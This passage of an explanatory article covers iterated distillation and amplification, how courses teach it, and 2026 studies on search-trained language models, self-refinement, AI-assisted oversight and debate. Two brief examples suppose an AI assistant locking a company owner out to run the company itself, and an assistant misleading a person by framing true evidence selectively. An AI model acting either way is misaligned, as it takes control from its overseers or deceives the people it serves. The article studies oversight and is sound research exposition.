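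On all five problems, *X* learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm that split up the questions. If a person had to provide the examples, this difference could determine whether the method was practical.

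In the experiments, errors also passed from one level to the next. *X* was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, and the amplified system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than *X* was on the easier questions used to answer them. If *X* is right 98% of the time and an answer needs two independent subanswers, both will be right only about 96% of the time. Some checks limited these errors. In the shortest-path problem, for example, the algorithm could reject an answer from *X* after looking up its first step and finding that it was not connected to the starting point.

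Few real tasks offer such checks. The office planner cannot look up whether a neighbourhood will suit the staff, and may not know how best to divide the question. Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments do not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them if they did. OpenAI had not yet used real people to provide the training signal, though it planned to. The experiments also barely test alignment, since the correct answer to a shortest-path question does not depend on what anyone wants.

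## How much did the video spread the idea, and is it still a good introduction?

Some guides and courses recommend the video, but this shows little about how many people learned about IDA from it. The clearest recommendation comes from Chi Nguyen, who spent about four weeks on the subject during a summer fellowship in 2019 and published *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* a year later without updating it. Nguyen lists the main resources at the time: Christiano's series of posts, Cotra's post, the video, a list of frequently asked questions and a podcast interview with Christiano. Nguyen thought none of them was both easy and complete. The video was one of the easy ones, and Nguyen still refers readers to it for an explanation of how AlphaGo Zero works.

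At least one course assigns the video. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, has used a textbook called AI Safety Fundamentals Express, in which it is the gentle introduction to a week on dividing up tasks.

A better-known course, Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* (2022), left the video out. Its week on dividing up tasks includes the 2018 paper by Christiano and colleagues among the core readings, and lists Cotra's post as optional reading for the comparison with AlphaGo. Ngo didn't object to Miles's videos in general, since an earlier week offers another of them as an accessible introduction to a different problem. One cohort of the course had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, according to *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, so listing the video would have brought it a small but very interested audience.

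Miles's channel had 145,000 subscribers in March 2024, and its top video had about 600,000 views, according to the notes for *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024). According to the same notes, Miles has educated thousands of people, including many who now work in the field. All of this describes the channel, and the video on iterated distillation and amplification may have had a much smaller audience than the channel's most popular one.

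Even an exact view count would not show what viewers learned. Someone who stops after two minutes can count as a view, and students may skip the video even if a course assigns it. People who watch it and later work on AI safety may have been planning to do so anyway. A better test would be to ask viewers, a week later, how they would train an assistant to plan an office move without a score to train on. Their answers could then be compared with those of people who had read Cotra's post. Many viewers might remember how the Go program improves but forget that IDA, unlike Go, has no winner to learn from.

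### What courses teach now

The video is still a sensible introduction to the loop, since AlphaGo Zero works the same way as it did in 2019. But IDA has become less prominent in teaching. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* shows that in early 2023 the successor to Ngo's course still had a full week on task decomposition, with about 110 minutes of material, and another on adversarial techniques for oversight. BlueDot, which runs the course, now has a unit on training safer models. Its *More safety techniques* section has three core readings totalling 25 minutes, one of which is about scaling human feedback to complex tasks. The optional resources cover debate and weak-to-strong generalisation, and no title mentions IDA. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) also mentions debate and weak-to-strong generalisation in its week on oversight, but not IDA.

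In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI system picks the winner. Weak-to-strong generalisation means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments, in the hope that it learns what the supervisor meant without copying the supervisor's mistakes. Unlike IDA, it doesn't try to make the supervisor stronger. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method that requires even less of the supervisor, which only has to make useful criticisms, not solve the task or judge the whole answer. In its experiments, training on such criticisms improved the stronger model.

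IDA still has a full section in CeSIA's textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification*. The chapter also covers reliability amplification, which the Go example does not show. If a model makes the wrong decision 1% of the time and a task needs ten decisions, at least one will be wrong in about 9.6% of tasks. CeSIA suggests running several copies and taking a majority vote. With three copies whose mistakes are independent, each vote would go wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and at least one of ten votes would go wrong in about 0.3% of tasks. But if the copies share a mistake, like the one about the landlord and the repairs, they will all vote for the same wrong answer.

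A viewer also needs to know that Christiano wants the finished system to be competitive and corrigible. Nguyen's guide explains that a competitive system is about as capable and efficient as any unsafe system people could build instead. If it were not, people might use the unsafe one. A corrigible system leaves people in control even when taking control would serve their long-term goals. For example, a corrigible assistant would not lock a company's owner out, even if it could run the company better and would be acting on the owner's deepest values. Christiano hopes corrigibility is easier to learn than a complete account of human values, since an assistant does not need to understand people very well to see that they would object to losing control.

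### Language models that learn from search

Most research on overseeing AI systems is about how a person could check an answer. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this research neglects how a model learns to give the right answers. Researchers trying to improve language models' reasoning have been working on that question, sometimes with the same tree search that AlphaGo Zero used.

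Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, let a language model search through possible solutions to a problem. Each move is a stretch of reasoning, a call to an outside tool or a final answer. The search branches when the model becomes unusually uncertain about what to write next. When a line of reasoning reaches an answer, a verifier or a reward model scores it, and the search uses the scores to update the value of each step in that line.

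Language causes a problem that Go does not have. Two moves in Go put stones in different places, but two paragraphs can express the same idea in different words. In one of the researchers' examples, the search had visited branch A eight times. Branch B made the same substitution in different words, and branch C tried a new approach. The search had visited each of these once. The standard rule adds a bonus to each branch's value,

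√(log(*N* + 1) / *n*),

where *N* is the total number of visits and *n* is the number for that branch. (This leaves out a constant that sets how much the search explores.) With ten visits in total, B and C both get a bonus of 1.55, although B has nothing new to offer.

Zhang and colleagues replace *n* with an estimate of how familiar the idea is. Each time the model writes something, a small added network uses the model's internal representation of the text to predict a new set of random coin flips, written as +1 and −1. Because the flips are random, the best prediction is the average of the flips already paired with that representation. After one flip the average is +1 or −1, but after *n* flips its expected square is 1/*n*, so a prediction close to zero means that the idea has come up often. B's representation is similar to A's, so the network gives B a similar familiarity estimate. If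 A and B both get an estimated count of 8 and C gets 1, B's bonus falls to 0.60 and C's rises to 1.70, so the search is more likely to try the new approach.

Training then makes a step more likely if its value is above the average score for that problem. This rewards steps that led to good results, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network imitates how often the search visited each move. When the researchers used the new count in both training and testing, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 4.96 percentage points higher than with standard tree search for one model and 4.37 points higher for another. They also report that training with tree search often does only modestly better than simpler methods, which sample several complete answers and reinforce the better ones.

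The method relies on something outside the model to score the answers. Known answers do this for mathematics problems, as the rules do for Go. A reward model could score an office plan, but the assistant would then be learning to optimize for a proxy again.

The board-game method described earlier, from Molfetta and colleagues, also uses rules to check its training data. It replays every search record and discards any that the game's rules do not reproduce. As a control, the researchers trained the same small model on moves from a simple rule-following program that did no search. This raised the model's average on the mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the search records, so most of the improvement did not depend on search. Training a Llama model on the search records barely changed its mathematics average, which was 19.5 before and 19.2 after.

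### A loop without an answer key

*Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to IDA's loop because its method trains a model without correct answers. The model solves a problem, then solves it again given its previous solution, which is labelled "a previous attempt" with no indication of whether it is right. Repeating this several times is a kind of amplification. For distillation, a frozen copy of the original model is given one of these solutions and guides the current model, which has to answer without it. The improved model then writes new solutions, and the process starts again.

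Whether a second attempt helps depends on how often it repairs a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Wu and colleagues call these probabilities *f* and *b*. If they stay constant, repeated attempts bring accuracy toward

*f* / (*f* + *b*).

Suppose each new attempt corrects 20% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gets 55% on its second attempt and approaches 67% with further attempts. A model that starts at 80% drops to 76% on its second attempt because it has more right answers to lose.

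Their theory also suggests a limit to the loop. In an idealised version of the training, the model's first attempt after *n* updates is as good as the original model's attempt number *n* + 1. Training therefore helps the model reach sooner, but not surpass, the level the original model would reach after endless attempts. If the same holds for IDA, its limit depends on how far a person with assistants could get by working on a problem for a very long time.

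On five competition mathematics benchmarks, the largest of three models improved as follows.

| Version of the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | 60.1% |
| Trained, one attempt | 64.2% |
| Original, repeated attempts | 66.3% |
| Trained, repeated attempts | 72.2% |

Distillation again captured some, but not all, of the benefit of the slower process. The researchers trained on the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers, so these gains may not carry over fully to new questions. They could measure the gains only because someone knew the answers. No person takes part in this loop, so the model can't learn from it that the client cares about the staff's commute.

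### Can AI help people oversee AI?

IDA also needs people to judge better with AI help than without it, which the 2018 experiments did not test. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They tried two kinds of help. In one, an AI system suggested three answers with reasons. In the other, it split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could also change the AI's answers.

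The researchers took the most common answer from three people on each question. They also looked separately at the questions the AI system got wrong when it answered alone, since those are where people need to correct it.

| Kind of help | Accuracy on all questions, without and with help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Three suggested answers | 62.5% and 61.7% | 36.7% and 20.6% |
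| Subtasks | 62.5% and 64.5% | 36.2% and 21.8% |

With the questions split up, people were slightly more accurate overall but much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In IDA, the next model would learn those mistakes from the overseer. The comparison does not prove that the help caused the drop. It is also only a partial test of amplification, because the AI system divided up the questions, which is the person's job in Christiano's scheme. On one set of questions the system filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its work. *H* might do better by choosing what to ask, but would still have to notice when an answer was wrong.

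True answers can mislead people too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which still lists amplification among the main proposals for oversight, points out that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how a person interprets it. For example, an assistant could recommend an office to *H* by reporting its low rent and good light without mentioning the long commute.

Debate had better results with human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, then choose again after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements. The gain from debate is encouraging, but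 guessing would get 50%, and the researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may have been chance. This matters for IDA because the 2018 procedure saves human effort by training *H*′ to take over the person's role. Even if people learn to use AI help well, developers would still have to check that *H*′ does too.
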